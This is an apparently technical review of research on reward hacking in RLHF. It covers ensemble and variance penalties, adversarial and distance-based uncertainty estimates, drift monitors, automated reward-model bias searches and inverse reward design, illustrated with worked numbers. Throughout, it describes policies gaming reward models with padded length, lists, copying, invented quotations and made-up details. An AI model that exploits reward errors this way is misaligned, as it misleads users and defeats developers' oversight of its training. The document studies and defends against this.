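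| Response | Members' scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.2, −1.2 | 1.4 | −1.2 | 1.7 | 0.55 |
| B | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.004 | 1.00 |

The mean picks A, and the other two rules pick B. The variance penalty picks B only when λ, which the developer sets, is above about 0.24.

Whether B is the right choice depends on whether the fifth member is right about A, which can't be determined from the scores alone. If A contains an invented quotation, and only the fifth member has learned to check quotations against the article, A may deserve about −1.2, and picking B avoids a bad mistake. If the fifth member has simply misjudged A, then A is worth about 2, and pessimism has lost a full point of reward.

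If the five scores were an accurate sample of what A might be worth, A would be the better choice, because its expected reward is higher. A developer who prefers B must believe either that the harm from a bad response outweighs an equally large gain, or that the ensemble tends to overrate the responses that optimization finds.

### One formula behind the rules

Hahami and colleagues derive all three rules from a single problem. Let p be a probability distribution over the rewards that a response might deserve. For an ensemble, p can simply give each member's score a probability of 1/K. An imaginary adversary replaces p with a less favorable distribution Q, but pays a price β for moving away from p:

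effective reward = minimum over Q of { average of r under Q + β × KL(Q ‖ p) }

To solve this, define a distribution that shifts probability toward low rewards:

Q*(r) = p(r) × exp(−r/β) / Z, where Z = E[exp(−r/β)]

E is the average under p. Writing out the KL divergences shows that, for every Q,

average of r under Q + β × KL(Q ‖ p) = β × KL(Q ‖ Q*) − β log Z

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The adversary therefore does best with Q = Q*, which leaves

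effective reward = −β log E[exp(−r/β)]

When β is very large, the adversary can't afford to change p, and the effective reward is the mean. As β approaches zero, changes become free. The adversary puts all the probability on the lowest score, which gives the minimum. Between these limits, expanding the logarithm gives

effective reward = mean − variance / (2β) + third central moment / (6β²) − …

If p is a normal distribution, every term after the variance is zero, and the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β) is exact. For other distributions it is an approximation, which can be poor. For the two responses above:

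| β | λ = 1/(2β) | Effective reward of A | Variance penalty applied to A | Effective reward of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 1.31 | 1.32 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 5 | −1.04 | −7.10 | 0.98 |

At β = 1, the adversary puts 87% of the probability on the fifth member's score. The variance penalty is too lenient in this case because one of A's scores is far below the rest. At β = 0.1, the penalty is far too harsh, giving A a reward of −7.1 although no member scored it below −1.2. Hahami and colleagues point out that no distribution over the members' scores could have an average that low. They still recommend the variance penalty for small ensembles, because a handful of scores gives poor estimates of the later terms.

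They also suggest using the coefficient of the policy's KL penalty as β so that developers don't have to choose λ, although they acknowledge that the two coefficients serve different purposes and need not be equal. This can produce extreme values of λ. Coste and colleagues trained policies with a KL coefficient of 0.01 and a λ of 0.1, whereas the formula would set λ to 50. Hahami and colleagues suspect that hand-tuned values of λ compensate for variances that don't match the real uncertainty.

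This result depends on assuming an adversary. The same paper derives a mirror-image formula, β log E[exp(r/β)], by treating the uncertain reward as evidence about whether a response is optimal and averaging over the possibilities. That formula raises the reward of uncertain responses, so uncertainty alone doesn't imply pessimism. The paper is purely theoretical. It clarifies the assumptions behind each rule, but only experiments can show whether any of them reduces reward hacking.

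### The first tests with ensembles

Coste and colleagues ran the first systematic test in 2023. They followed Gao and colleagues' design, using a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters, a policy with 1.4 billion, and ensembles of five proxy reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds. Most proxies had only 44 million parameters. The researchers tested both clean labels and noisy labels, a quarter of which were reversed.

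With best-of-n sampling, they drew as many as 12,500 responses per prompt. All three rules ended with gold scores about 30% higher than the average for single proxies, or about 75% higher when the labels were noisy. The gold score never declined under the minimum or the variance penalty, and it declined under the mean only when the labels were noisy. Averaging the members therefore accounts for much of the gain, and pessimism helped most clearly when the labels were unreliable. Yang and colleagues later found that a penalty based on a Laplace variance also helped in best-of-n sampling.

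Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, taking the ensemble's minimum reward or penalizing its variance reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it without notably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2.

Coste and colleagues also tracked the variance among the ensemble members' scores during training. When the policy optimized the mean, the variance roughly tripled with clean labels and grew about 2.5 times with noisy ones. With the variance penalty and noisy labels, it grew by only about 20%. They take this as a hint that the penalty stops the policy from exploiting whichever member overrates a response. But a policy penalized for variance will keep it low whether or not the errors shrink, so the gold scores are better evidence.

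The results did not depend much on the exact λ, and ensembles of four or five did noticeably better than ensembles of three. The advantage also held for proxies with 1.3 billion parameters, almost as many as the policy. Hahami and colleagues later noted that, in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, taking the minimum score could do worse than taking the mean when the ensemble was small or its members were too alike. They attribute this to the minimum discarding every score except the lowest.

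### A worst case for the whole policy

Penalizing each response separately can combine worst cases that can't all be true. Suppose half of the assistant's summaries are more formal than average, half are less formal, and the reward model's estimate of formality's value is uncertain. Separate penalties lower the reward of the formal summaries in case the model overrates formality, and the reward of the informal ones in case it underrates formality, even though it can't be doing both.

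Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, avoid this by choosing one worst-case reward function for all the responses together. Their method, AdvPO, uses a linear head on the reward model's final embedding e. The policy maximizes the following quantity, while the adversary chooses the head's weights to minimize it:

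average reward of the policy's responses − average reward of reference responses − β × KL

The adversary can't move the weights further than a distance b from their trained values. The distance takes the training data into account, so the weights can move further in directions with less evidence. The reference responses are any acceptable answers, such as ones that people wrote or ones from the starting policy. If g is the average embedding of the policy's responses minus that of the reference responses, the adversary lowers the objective by

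b √(gᵀ M⁻¹ g)

M summarizes the training embeddings, much as H does in the Laplace approximation. Averaging the embeddings before computing the penalty can lower it. In a simple example with no reference responses, b = 1, and M equal to the identity matrix, half the summaries have the embedding (1, 1) and half have (1, −1), where the second feature is formality. Computed separately, the penalty is √2 (about 1.41) for every summary. The average embedding is (1, 0), so the joint penalty is 1. Reference responses reduce the penalty further, because any feature they share with the policy's responses cancels in g.

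In a simulation with a 13-billion-parameter gold model and a 7-billion-parameter proxy, ordinary reinforcement learning overoptimized on both chatbot dialogues and summaries of Reddit posts. AdvPO avoided this and kept its policy closer to the starting policy. Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models on real human preferences and used a combination of GPT-4 and human labelers to judge the resulting policies. The table gives the win and loss percentages, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

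| Comparison | Dialogues: wins, losses | Reddit summaries: wins, losses |
|---|---|---|
| Separate penalties against ordinary training | 33.5, 27.0 | 50, 30 |
| AdvPO against ordinary training | 31.0, 20.0 | 75, 18 |
| AdvPO against separate penalties | 36.0, 24.5 | 67, 30 |
| AdvPO against ordinary training with reference responses | 35.5, 25.0 | 55, 39 |

Separate penalties already improved on ordinary training, and AdvPO improved on them with the same uncertainty estimate. On the Reddit summaries, much of AdvPO's lead over ordinary training comes from the reference responses. The lead shrinks from 57 points to 16 when ordinary training also uses them. That 16-point lead and the 10-point lead on dialogues are better measures of what pessimism contributed.

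### Blending the worst case with a best guess

A developer can also soften the minimum by mixing it with an ordinary reward. Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, train the policy on

w × (objective with the most confident head) + (1 − w) × (objective with the worst-case head)

Their reward model has five heads on a shared backbone, and each head predicts a mean and a standard deviation. The most confident head for a response is the one with the smallest standard deviation. They argue against using the worst case alone because it tends to produce mediocre results everywhere, relies on a precise description of the uncertainty, and throws away useful information when the best guess is close to the truth.

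They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with different values of w. The gain in average benchmark accuracy over using the most confident head alone grew during training, from 0.99% after 200 steps to 2.42% after 800 steps with w = 0.4, and from 1.40% to 2.03% with w = 0.6. The benchmarks test knowledge, arithmetic and reasoning rather than the preferences the reward model learned, so they are better for detecting damage from bad rewards than for measuring whether people would like the responses more.

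Yan and colleagues also argue that underrating a response is safer than overrating it. A prompt usually has several good responses, so a policy that misses one can still find another, whereas an overrated bad response can pull training in the wrong direction. In their experiments, policies trained on the lowest score among the heads did better than those trained on the highest on 12 of 16 benchmarks.

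Another of their experiments suggests that part of this advantage comes from the policy learning less. They replaced the heads' scores with random numbers, so the rewards contained no information. Accuracy fell most when the policy trained on a single random score, less with the minimum of the random scores, and least with a constant reward, which gives the policy nothing to learn from. The minimum of five random numbers from a normal distribution varies about a third less than a single one, so it is a weaker training signal. This does less harm when the rewards are worthless, but it would also slow learning from good rewards.

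### Fewer bad runs, but the same average

Banerjee and colleagues make the KL penalty depend on the uncertainty and keep the reward unchanged. They multiply the penalty for changing a response's probability by the variance of its score, so the policy incurs a small penalty for moving toward responses with reliable scores and a large one for moving toward those with uncertain scores.

One experiment compared 80 GPT-2 policies trained with this method to 80 trained with an ordinary KL penalty. Ten reward models supplied the rewards and variances, and a larger reward model served as the true objective. With the ordinary penalty, 29% of policies did no better than the starting policy, compared with 5% with this method. The average true reward was 0.34 with this method and 0.31 with the ordinary penalty, a difference well within chance. A lower risk of a bad result is valuable to a developer who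 can do only one training run, even if the average stays the same.

They repeated the comparison with two newer policies, replacing the ensemble with language models that gave an interval for each score. The risk fell in all six cases, from 36% to 7% in one and from 29% to 24% in two others. In these tests they drew each reward at random from the interval and took the midpoint as the true reward, so the errors averaged out to zero. Their theory similarly assumes that each score equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. But reward hacking often exploits systematic errors, which do not average out.

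The method also changes the overall strength of the KL penalty. An interval 30 points wide has a variance of 75, which makes the penalty 75 times as strong as the ordinary one. A uniformly stronger penalty might also have steadied the policies, so the results don't isolate the benefit of varying the penalty from response to response.

### Does uncertainty limit the error?

All these methods depend on large errors coming with large uncertainty. Singha states this as an explicit assumption:

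expected size of the reward error ≤ f(ensemble disagreement, annotator disagreement)

where f increases with both. If it holds, a response with little uncertainty can't be badly overrated, and a large enough penalty protects against all the others.

Zhang and colleagues derive a bound of this kind instead of assuming it. With high probability,

|true reward − predicted reward| ≤ b √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e) + constant

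Their proof assumes that the network is infinitely wide and that the true reward is close to a linear function of the embedding. They drop the constant from the bound because it is the same for every response and doesn't affect which ones are more uncertain. But if the embedding lacks something people care about, the constant has to cover the resulting error. A score can then seem certain and still be very wrong, because the part of the bound that the method uses can be close to zero while the error is large.

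M can also overstate the evidence, because it adds up the embeddings of individual responses, while comparisons provide information only about the differences between responses. Suppose both summaries in every training pair have a headline. The value of a headline then can't be learned from the comparisons, but each summary still adds to M as if it were evidence about that value. If a policy started to write several headlines, the uncertainty estimate would therefore be too low.

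The evidence is mixed. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, their uncertainty estimate rose as the gap between proxy and gold scores widened. It tracked the gap better than an ensemble of three smaller reward models did, especially on the Reddit summaries. But the gap and the uncertainty estimate both tend to grow during training, so they can rise together even if the estimate is poor at separating good responses from bad ones at any given step. On a fixed set of comparisons, Gleave and Irving found only a weak link between ensemble variance and error.

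Singha's own experiments are a weak test of the assumption, because they build much of the link between uncertainty and error into the environment. An agent moves around a grid, loses 0.1 points per step and earns 10 for reaching a goal. Some squares are traps that pay 4 points each time but are bad according to the true objective. The agent divides its estimate of an action's value by

1 + λ(α × ensemble disagreement + β × annotator disagreement)

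On the largest grid, trap visits over 100 episodes fell 93.6%, from about 4,290 to 274. But annotator disagreement marked the traps by design, because one of the three simulated annotators gave ratings with a standard deviation of 1.0 at the traps and 0.2 elsewhere. A version without the annotators still cut trap visits on the smallest grid from 16.2 to 4, which is better evidence that ensemble disagreement helps.

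Avoiding the traps did not make the agent successful. Its average observed reward on the largest grid fell from 166 to 1.2, although much of the 166 came from the traps. On the smallest grid, its true return rose from −19.8 to only −4.0, which is what an agent would get if it used all 40 steps without reaching the goal or a trap. However, Singha reports that the agent does learn to reach the goal.

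Another problem with the division is that more uncertainty raises the score of an action with a negative value. For example, dividing −2 by 2 gives −1. Singha's proof that uncertainty always lowers the score covers only positive values. The rule would be especially risky with Bradley–Terry rewards because their zero point is arbitrary.

A penalty can work even if the bound is loose, because it only has to rank the better response first. The earlier draft with an invented quotation got scores of 0.6, 1.1, 2.9, 3.0 and 3.4, and the draft with a genuine quotation got scores from 1.8 to 2.2. Using the mean ranks the invented quotation first, by 2.2 to 2.0. Using the minimum ranks the genuine one first, by 1.8 to 0.6, and so does the variance penalty with λ = 0.5, by 1.99 to 1.57, although both still score the invented quotation above its true reward of 0.

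That protection may fail under further optimization. Suppose the article has only one good line to quote, and each member's score rises by a fixed amount with every additional invented quotation. A draft with four invented quotations then has a minimum score of 2.4, higher than the honest draft's 1.8. Coste and colleagues point out that taking the minimum protects against overoptimization only while at least one member does not overrate the response, and all five overrate this draft. The variance penalty works better in this example because the variance grows with the square of the number of invented quotations, while the mean grows linearly. The penalized score peaks at 1.86 with two inventions and then falls. If all five members had overrated the invented quotations by the same amount, there would have been no variance to penalize.

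### The cost of pessimism

The bound is supposed to guarantee a small error when the uncertainty is small, but a large uncertainty doesn't imply a large error. A penalty still lowers the response's reward based on how large the error might be.

Suppose the assistant summarizes a complicated court case as a timeline, a format missing from the training data. The five members give it 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points, and readers would give it 3. Every member gives an ordinary summary about 2.2, and readers would too. With λ = 0.5, the timeline's penalized score is 2.0, and its minimum is 1, so the ordinary summary ranks higher under both pessimistic rules. Readers would rate it 0.8 points lower than the timeline, yet reinforcement learning would lead the policy to produce fewer and fewer timelines. If developers collect new comparisons only from that policy's responses, the reward model may never learn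 that readers like timelines.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) argues that too much pessimism toward the whole policy can underrate good policies and exclude them, and that KL penalties cause this unnecessarily. It proposes training the reward model itself to give pessimistic scores that a policy can safely optimize without a KL penalty. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) found more reward hacking after more conservative initial training, but it tested only three settings.

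Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, similarly criticize methods that keep the distribution of selected responses close to the original one for treating all unfamiliar responses alike, which blocks some that are better and only slightly unusual. They instead penalize individual responses. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses from the policy, then subtract a multiple of the network's error from the reward. The error is larger on unusual responses, so these are penalized more. Training the network requires prompts but no human labels.

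They tested the penalty by choosing among 512 answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained the small network only on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, but also tested it on harder math problems and a varied set of reasoning tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward score | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
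| Reward score minus penalty | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

Subtracting the penalty from the reward score helped on all three. On GSM8K, selection by reward score alone had peaked at 79.3% with fewer answers to choose from, so most of the improvement came from preventing the later decline. Selection by the penalty alone, which ignores the reward model and chooses the most typical answer, did almost as well as the combined score on GSM8K and better on the other two. This partly reflects the particular reward model, which had become actively misleading on the reasoning tasks.

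The penalty measures how unusual a response is, not whether its reward is wrong, so it would still lower the timeline's score. Yu and colleagues' tests were unlikely to reveal this drawback because each problem has one correct answer, and a model that can solve a problem will often reach that answer in a typical way. The drawback is probably greater in open-ended writing, where readers may like an unusual response best.

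## Why do some reward hacks leave every ensemble member confident?

A penalty on disagreement can discourage a hack only if the ensemble members score it differently. In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues at Google found several hacks that ensembles failed to stop, even when each member was built on a separately pretrained language model.

### Twenty-five reward models per task

They pretrained T5, a Google language model, from scratch five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). Each run used a different random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of web text. They then fine-tuned every pretrained model into a reward model five times, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. This let them compare two kinds of five-member ensemble: fine-tuned ensembles, whose members all start from the same pretrained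 model, and separately pretrained ensembles, whose members each start from a different one.

The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, replying helpfully in a conversation, and summarizing news articles without contradicting them. The reward models for the first two tasks learned from human comparisons, while those for news summaries learned to judge whether one text follows from another.

On held-out data similar to the training data, reward models for the same task had almost the same accuracy. The largest models averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries, 69.2% on helpful replies and 91.3% on news summaries.

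The differences between the reward models became clearer under optimization. When one of the largest reward models picked the best of 64 Reddit summaries, its average score rose from 0.67 for a single random summary to 2.88 for its pick. Reward models with the same pretraining gave the picks 2.63 on average, and those with different pretraining gave them 2.35. Measured by those scores, the gain was 89% as large with the same pretraining and 76% as large with different pretraining. Two reward models chose the same summary out of 64 in 43% of cases if they shared pretraining and in 26% if they didn't. During reinforcement learning, the reward models' rankings of the policy's responses also grew less alike, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

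This extra disagreement made separately pretrained ensembles more useful. A larger T5 reward model, trained on the same preferences, compared the chosen responses with those of the starting policy:

| Reward used for selection | Reddit summaries, best of 64: win rate | Helpful replies, best of 32: win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of a separately pretrained ensemble | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Mean of a fine-tuned ensemble | 87.3% | 80.5% |
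| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |

Averaging contributed more to the gains than pessimism did. On the Reddit summaries, subtracting the standard deviation from the separately pretrained ensemble's mean lowered the win rate to 89.5%, and taking the minimum instead lowered it to 88.3%. Pessimism did slightly better than the mean only with the smallest reward models.

Reinforcement learning was a harder test. When Eisenstein and colleagues weakened the KL penalty on the Reddit task from 0.1 to 0.01, using the smallest reward models, the evaluator's score for the policy fell by 1.39 points with a single reward model, 0.92 with a fine-tuned ensemble and 0.45 with a separately pretrained one. The separately pretrained ensemble therefore prevented about two-thirds of the drop. This may overstate its benefit, because evaluation with a different language model, which had not been trained on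 the preference data, showed more reward hacking than evaluation with T5. These results are less favorable to ensembles than those of Coste and colleagues, who used labels from a gold reward model instead of people.

### Five hacks that survived

Eisenstein and colleagues then examined the policies' outputs and found five patterns that ensembles of separately pretrained 770-million-parameter reward models did not prevent.

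| Task | Change during reinforcement learning | Pattern in the preference data |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful replies | About half the replies became lists | About 8% were lists, among preferred and rejected replies alike |
| Reddit summaries | Length roughly doubled | Preferred summaries were slightly longer |
| Reddit summaries | The longest stretch shared with the post roughly doubled | People slightly preferred more copying |
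| News summaries | Summaries became much shorter | No preference data for this task |
| News summaries | Fewer summaries included numbers | No preference data for this task |

Policies trained against individual members showed the same tendencies as the policy trained against the ensemble's mean, though only three of the five members pushed the share of lists to about 50%. This similarity is indirect evidence of confidence, because it shows which habits the rewards encouraged, not how closely the members' scores agreed on each response. But Eisenstein and colleagues give an example in which all the reward models gave a positive score to a long-winded reply that failed to answer the question.

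The habits seem to have different causes. On the Reddit task, the policy exaggerated mild preferences for length and copying in the data. The data contain no overall preference for lists, so the reward models may have learned to reward something that usually accompanies them, such as apparent thoroughness, or may have inherited the preference from pretraining. On the news task, a short summary with no numbers has fewer chances to contradict the article, so the reward models may have correctly scored the quality they were trained to measure. Their training objective didn't include informativeness, and agreement among them could not reveal that omission.

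### Extrapolating in the same direction

An ensemble tends to estimate uncertainty well near its decision boundary, where two responses are about equally good, and to underestimate it far from the training data. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimization moves the policy away from that boundary, toward responses for which all the members extrapolate in the same wrong direction. They think other methods that don't measure distance from the training data, such as Monte Carlo dropout, may fail in the same way.

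Suppose the summaries in a training set have 20 to 60 words, and readers tend to prefer the longer ones. Five reward models learn to add 0.28, 0.29, 0.30, 0.31 and 0.32 points for every ten extra words. On average, they score a 60-word summary 0.6 points above a 40-word one, with a spread of 0.03, and a 300-word summary 7.8 points above it, with a spread of 0.41. If readers think the 300-word summary is no better than the 40-word one, the error is 7.8 points, about 19 times the spread.

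The spread grows with length but stays at about 5% of the score. The ensemble's minimum score for the 300-word summary is still 7.3. A variance penalty with λ = 0.5 lowers that summary's score by less than 0.1, and the penalized score keeps rising until the summary reaches about 12,000 words. λ would have to be about 43 to rank the 60-word summary above the 300-word one, and a penalty that large would also penalize many harmless disagreements.

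Afrin and Shihab describe the same failure by splitting each member's error into a shared part c and an individual part u. If these parts are independent and there are J members,

variance of the mean score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = (J − 1)/J × Var(u)

Disagreement doesn't depend on the error that members share. Suppose five members have a shared error variance of 4 and an individual error variance of 0.25. Their mean score has an error variance of 4.05, and their expected disagreement is 0.2. If they instead have no shared error and an individual error variance of 4, the mean's error variance is 0.8 and the expected disagreement is 3.2. Disagreement is 16 times as high in the second ensemble, even though the error variance of its mean score is about a fifth as large.

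Searching through more responses makes the shared error worse. If v is the variance of the mean score's error, and the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, Afrin and Shihab prove that the best of K responses is overrated on average by at most

√(2v log K)

apart from any constant offset for the prompt. For 64 responses, this limit is 5.8 points for the ensemble with shared errors and 2.6 for the one without.

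### Shared errors in newer and more varied models

If shared errors come from shared training, reward models from different developers should have fewer of them. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tests this by having four language models, from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families, evaluate a policy's solutions. The policy's reward is the average log-probability the four assign to answering "Yes". Training still ended in the same late collapse as with a single evaluator, apparently because the policy had found strategies that worked on all four. The experiment shows that adding different model families is not enough to prevent the collapse, but it doesn't rule out a benefit from penalizing disagreement, since the reward was a plain average and one of the evaluators was the policy itself.

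Afrin and Shihab cite two 2025 studies that document correlated failures across large model families, and Guneet Kohli's 2026 audit of evaluation panels, whose title reports nine judges but only two effective votes. They also cite Josef Chen's result that the correlation between pairs of models doesn't determine how often all of them fail on the same item. That joint failure rate matters for reward hacking because a policy only needs to find the cases where every model fails. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that ensembles of unbiased reward models mitigate reward hacking, but notes that members fine-tuned from the same base model may make similar errors.

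Some biases differ between models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (ICLR 2026) compared ten leading open-weight reward models. Those built on Meta's Llama models favored language about "agency" (roughly, competence and independence), while those built on Google's Gemma models favored "communion" (warmth and connection). The members of an ensemble built only on Llama would share the preference for agency, but the members of a mixed ensemble might disagree and so reveal it.

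Training ensemble members on different preference data can help too. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested a reward model biased toward the word "AI" on pairs of responses with similar content, only one of which contained the word. The model scored the response with "AI" higher in 76.9% of pairs. Four reward models from other developers, including the distributional models by Lou and Dorka, more often preferred the response without it. Disagreement could expose this bias if the ensemble included those models, but probably not if every member had learned from the biased data.

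### Measuring distance from the training data

Another approach is to raise the uncertainty whenever a response is far from the training data, even if the ensemble members agree. Eisenstein and colleagues recommended research on such methods. One example is the Gaussian-process layer that Xu and colleagues used to decide which pairs to send to a stronger judge.

A Gaussian process uses the similarity between two inputs to decide how much the reward of one reveals about the other. A common measure of similarity is

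exp(−distance² / (2ℓ²))

where ℓ sets how quickly similarity fades. In the length example, with ℓ = 30 words, a 300-word summary is 240 words from the longest training summary, and their similarity is about 10⁻¹⁴. The training data then provide almost no information about the longer summary. Its uncertainty returns to the level it had before training, and its predicted reward returns to the prior average instead of climbing to 7.8.

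Xu and colleagues approximate this process with fixed random functions φ of the embedding. For each pair of responses, the layer computes

u = √(1 + λ φᵀΣφ)

where Σ is the covariance of the layer's weights after training, and λ is a scaling factor. It then divides the predicted score difference by u. A difference of 3 implies 95% confidence when u is 1, and 88% when u is 1.5. The layer hardly changes the reward model's accuracy, which was 87.3% on RewardBench, compared with 87.7% for an ordinary version.

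The uncertainty was higher on unfamiliar benchmarks than on data like the training set, and the reward model was wrong more often on pairs with higher uncertainty. When Xu and colleagues sent the most uncertain 9.2% of RewardBench pairs to the stronger judge, accuracy rose to 89.2%, compared with 87.5% when they sent the same number of pairs chosen at random.

The hard part of RM-Bench is closer to the hacks that ensembles miss, because its worse responses have the more attractive style. The reward model was right on only 44.9% of these pairs, which is below chance. When the judge handled the most uncertain 10.7% of all RM-Bench pairs, accuracy on the hard part rose to 49.2%, barely better than the 48.0% from random selection. When the judge handled 44% of all pairs, accuracy on the hard part was 65.3% with uncertainty-based selection and 59.1% with random selection, while the judge alone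 reached 78.9%. The distance-based estimate therefore found some of the errors caused by style but missed many others.

It might also miss the list habit. The reward models for helpful replies learned from about 22,000 comparisons, and if 8% of the compared responses were lists, the training data contained roughly 3,500 of them. A new list would not be far from the training data, even though the policy wrote lists unusually often.

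### Tracking how the outputs drift

Developers can detect such a change without any uncertainty estimate by comparing the policy's responses with earlier ones. Eisenstein and colleagues did this with simple measurements, such as counting characters and using a text pattern to find lists. These measurements are easy to compute and interpret, but someone has to think of what to measure.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, look for drift in a reward model's internal representation instead. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each response into a representation s. Training rewards s for predicting human preferences and penalizes it for containing other information about the response. They then measure how far s is from the responses of the starting policy:

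D(s) = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the starting policy's representations. This quantity, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far a representation is from the mean, relative to normal variation. If length were the only feature, and the original summaries averaged 50 words with a standard deviation of 10, a 300-word summary would have a distance of 25.

Miao and colleagues flag a response if a distance that large would occur less than 1% of the time among the original responses. Their warning signal is the share of flagged responses, which should be about 1% if the policy hasn't changed. In their experiments, it stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. Responses that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking had much larger distances than other responses, for four starting models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. GPT-4 checked for known problems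 such as excessive caution, irrelevance and repetition, so the test is weaker evidence about unfamiliar hacks. The pattern did not appear in an ordinary reward model's representation, so developers can't simply add this monitor to any reward model they already have.

Miao and colleagues also penalized the distance by subtracting a multiple of D from the reward. They used GPT-4 to compare the resulting policies with two alternatives, on prompts that test helpfulness and prompts that test harmlessness. The table gives win and loss percentages.

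| Starting model | Against InfoRM without the penalty: helpful | Harmless | Against a variance-penalized ensemble: helpful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 28.2, 24.2 | 39.2, 16.3 | 50.3, 15.9 | 56.5, 10.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 31.5, 19.4 | 42.0, 20.3 | 56.1, 15.6 | 59.4, 15.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.5, 28.1 | 34.8, 19.6 | 49.0, 16.9 | 58.3, 12.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8, 20.8 | 43.6, 17.9 | 39.3, 20.1 | 58.1, 8.4 |

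The large leads over the ensemble come mostly from InfoRM itself, which led by nearly as much without the distance penalty. The penalty added little on helpful prompts and more on harmless ones, where InfoRM alone still showed some reward hacking. A KL penalty came closer on harmless prompts, where the distance penalty beat it by only 30.0% to 24.2% with Llama 2, compared with 57.0% to 13.0% on helpful prompts.

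The distance has the same form as the uncertainty of a Bayesian linear head, but uses the starting policy's responses instead of the evidence from comparisons. It therefore also penalizes good responses that are unusual, like the timeline of the court case. And because it is computed for each response separately, it can miss a large increase in a habit that was already common. Suppose 8% of the starting policy's replies are lists, and s has 100 independent features, one of which records whether a reply is a list. Being a list adds about 11 to a squared distance that averages 100, and a reply is flagged only above about 136. Most lists would not be flagged even if half the replies were lists, although counting the lists would reveal the change.

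### Searching for biases directly

Drift tracking works only after the policy has changed. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) presents a method that searches for biases in a reward model before anyone trains a policy against it. The method doesn't require an uncertainty estimate.

A language model reads sampled responses with their rewards and proposes attributes that the reward model might favor. Other language models then rewrite responses to add or remove each attribute while changing as little else as possible. For an attribute A, the method computes

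R(A) = average reward with A − average reward without A

J(A) = share of pairs in which an outside judge prefers the version with A

The attribute counts as a bias if R(A) is above zero and J(A) is below 0.5, meaning the reward model favors it but the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, does not. The search keeps the most promising attributes, uses a language model to generate variations of them, and repeats.

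Wang and colleagues applied this to Skywork-V2-8B, then the top-ranked model on RewardBench 2. They searched 20 topics and found 17 candidate biases in seven of them. Ten of these biases passed a strict statistical test on new prompts.

One surprising bias was that triple spaces between words raised the reward for answers about politics, by 0.41 on average in the search data, although the judge preferred them only 3% of the time. The search had started from spelling mistakes, which lowered the reward, and moved through repeated words to extra spacing.

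Another candidate closely resembles the invented quotations in the news summaries. When users asked about events that never happened, the search suggested that the reward model favored a short, uncited quotation from a named official. Wang and colleagues then tested made-up details in general. Adding them raised the reward by 2.52 points, but the judge preferred the versions with them only 15.6% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 2.52-point difference implies 93% confidence in the fabricated answer.

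To check what the search might miss, Wang and colleagues planted known biases, such as a preference for answers that begin with "Sure", and added random noise to the rewards. The search could propose the right attribute even when the noise was much stronger than the bias. It did worse when almost all or almost none of the sampled responses had the attribute, so a bias toward something that models rarely write is harder to find. Repeated variation may help, as it did with the triple spaces. The deepest search also found the best set of biases in a comparison that was run once.

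The method depends on the outside judge differing from the reward model, just as an ensemble depends on its members differing from one another. If the judge and the reward model both give high scores to made-up details, the search will not report them. Finding a reliable judge can be difficult. Afrin and Shihab compared two evaluators from different model families, both kept out of their ensembles. The evaluators' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on math problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

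Developers can try to remove the biases they find. *RewardExplainer* (2026) examined 50 pairs of responses scored by a 7-billion-parameter reward model and identified six likely biases, including preferences for redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and numerical statements of uncertainty. Fine-tuning on data built from these findings improved three reward models on two tests of bias and largely preserved their general accuracy. *One Bias After Another* (2026) studied five reward models, including the RewardBench 2 leader, and reduced the simpler biases by removing the signal that a probe detects in a model's internal activations. Neither method guarantees that a policy will behave better. Wang and colleagues note that a policy may never learn to exploit some of the biases they found, because the responses that trigger them, such as those with triple spaces, may be too unlike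 its usual writing.

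## Can uncertainty reveal something the designer left out?

Drift tracking and bias searches look for errors in an existing reward, while *Inverse Reward Design* starts from how the designer arrived at it. In that 2017 paper, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, consider a reward function that a person writes by hand, as a weighted sum of features, and tests in a limited set of situations. They propose treating the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, but only in the situations the designer had in mind.

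In one example, an engineer named Alice programs a robot to drive to a target. She expects only grass and dirt, so she rewards the robot for arriving quickly and staying off the grass. After deployment, the robot comes to a patch of lava. The reward she wrote gives lava some value by accident, and a robot that takes the reward literally relies on that value as much as on the penalty for grass.

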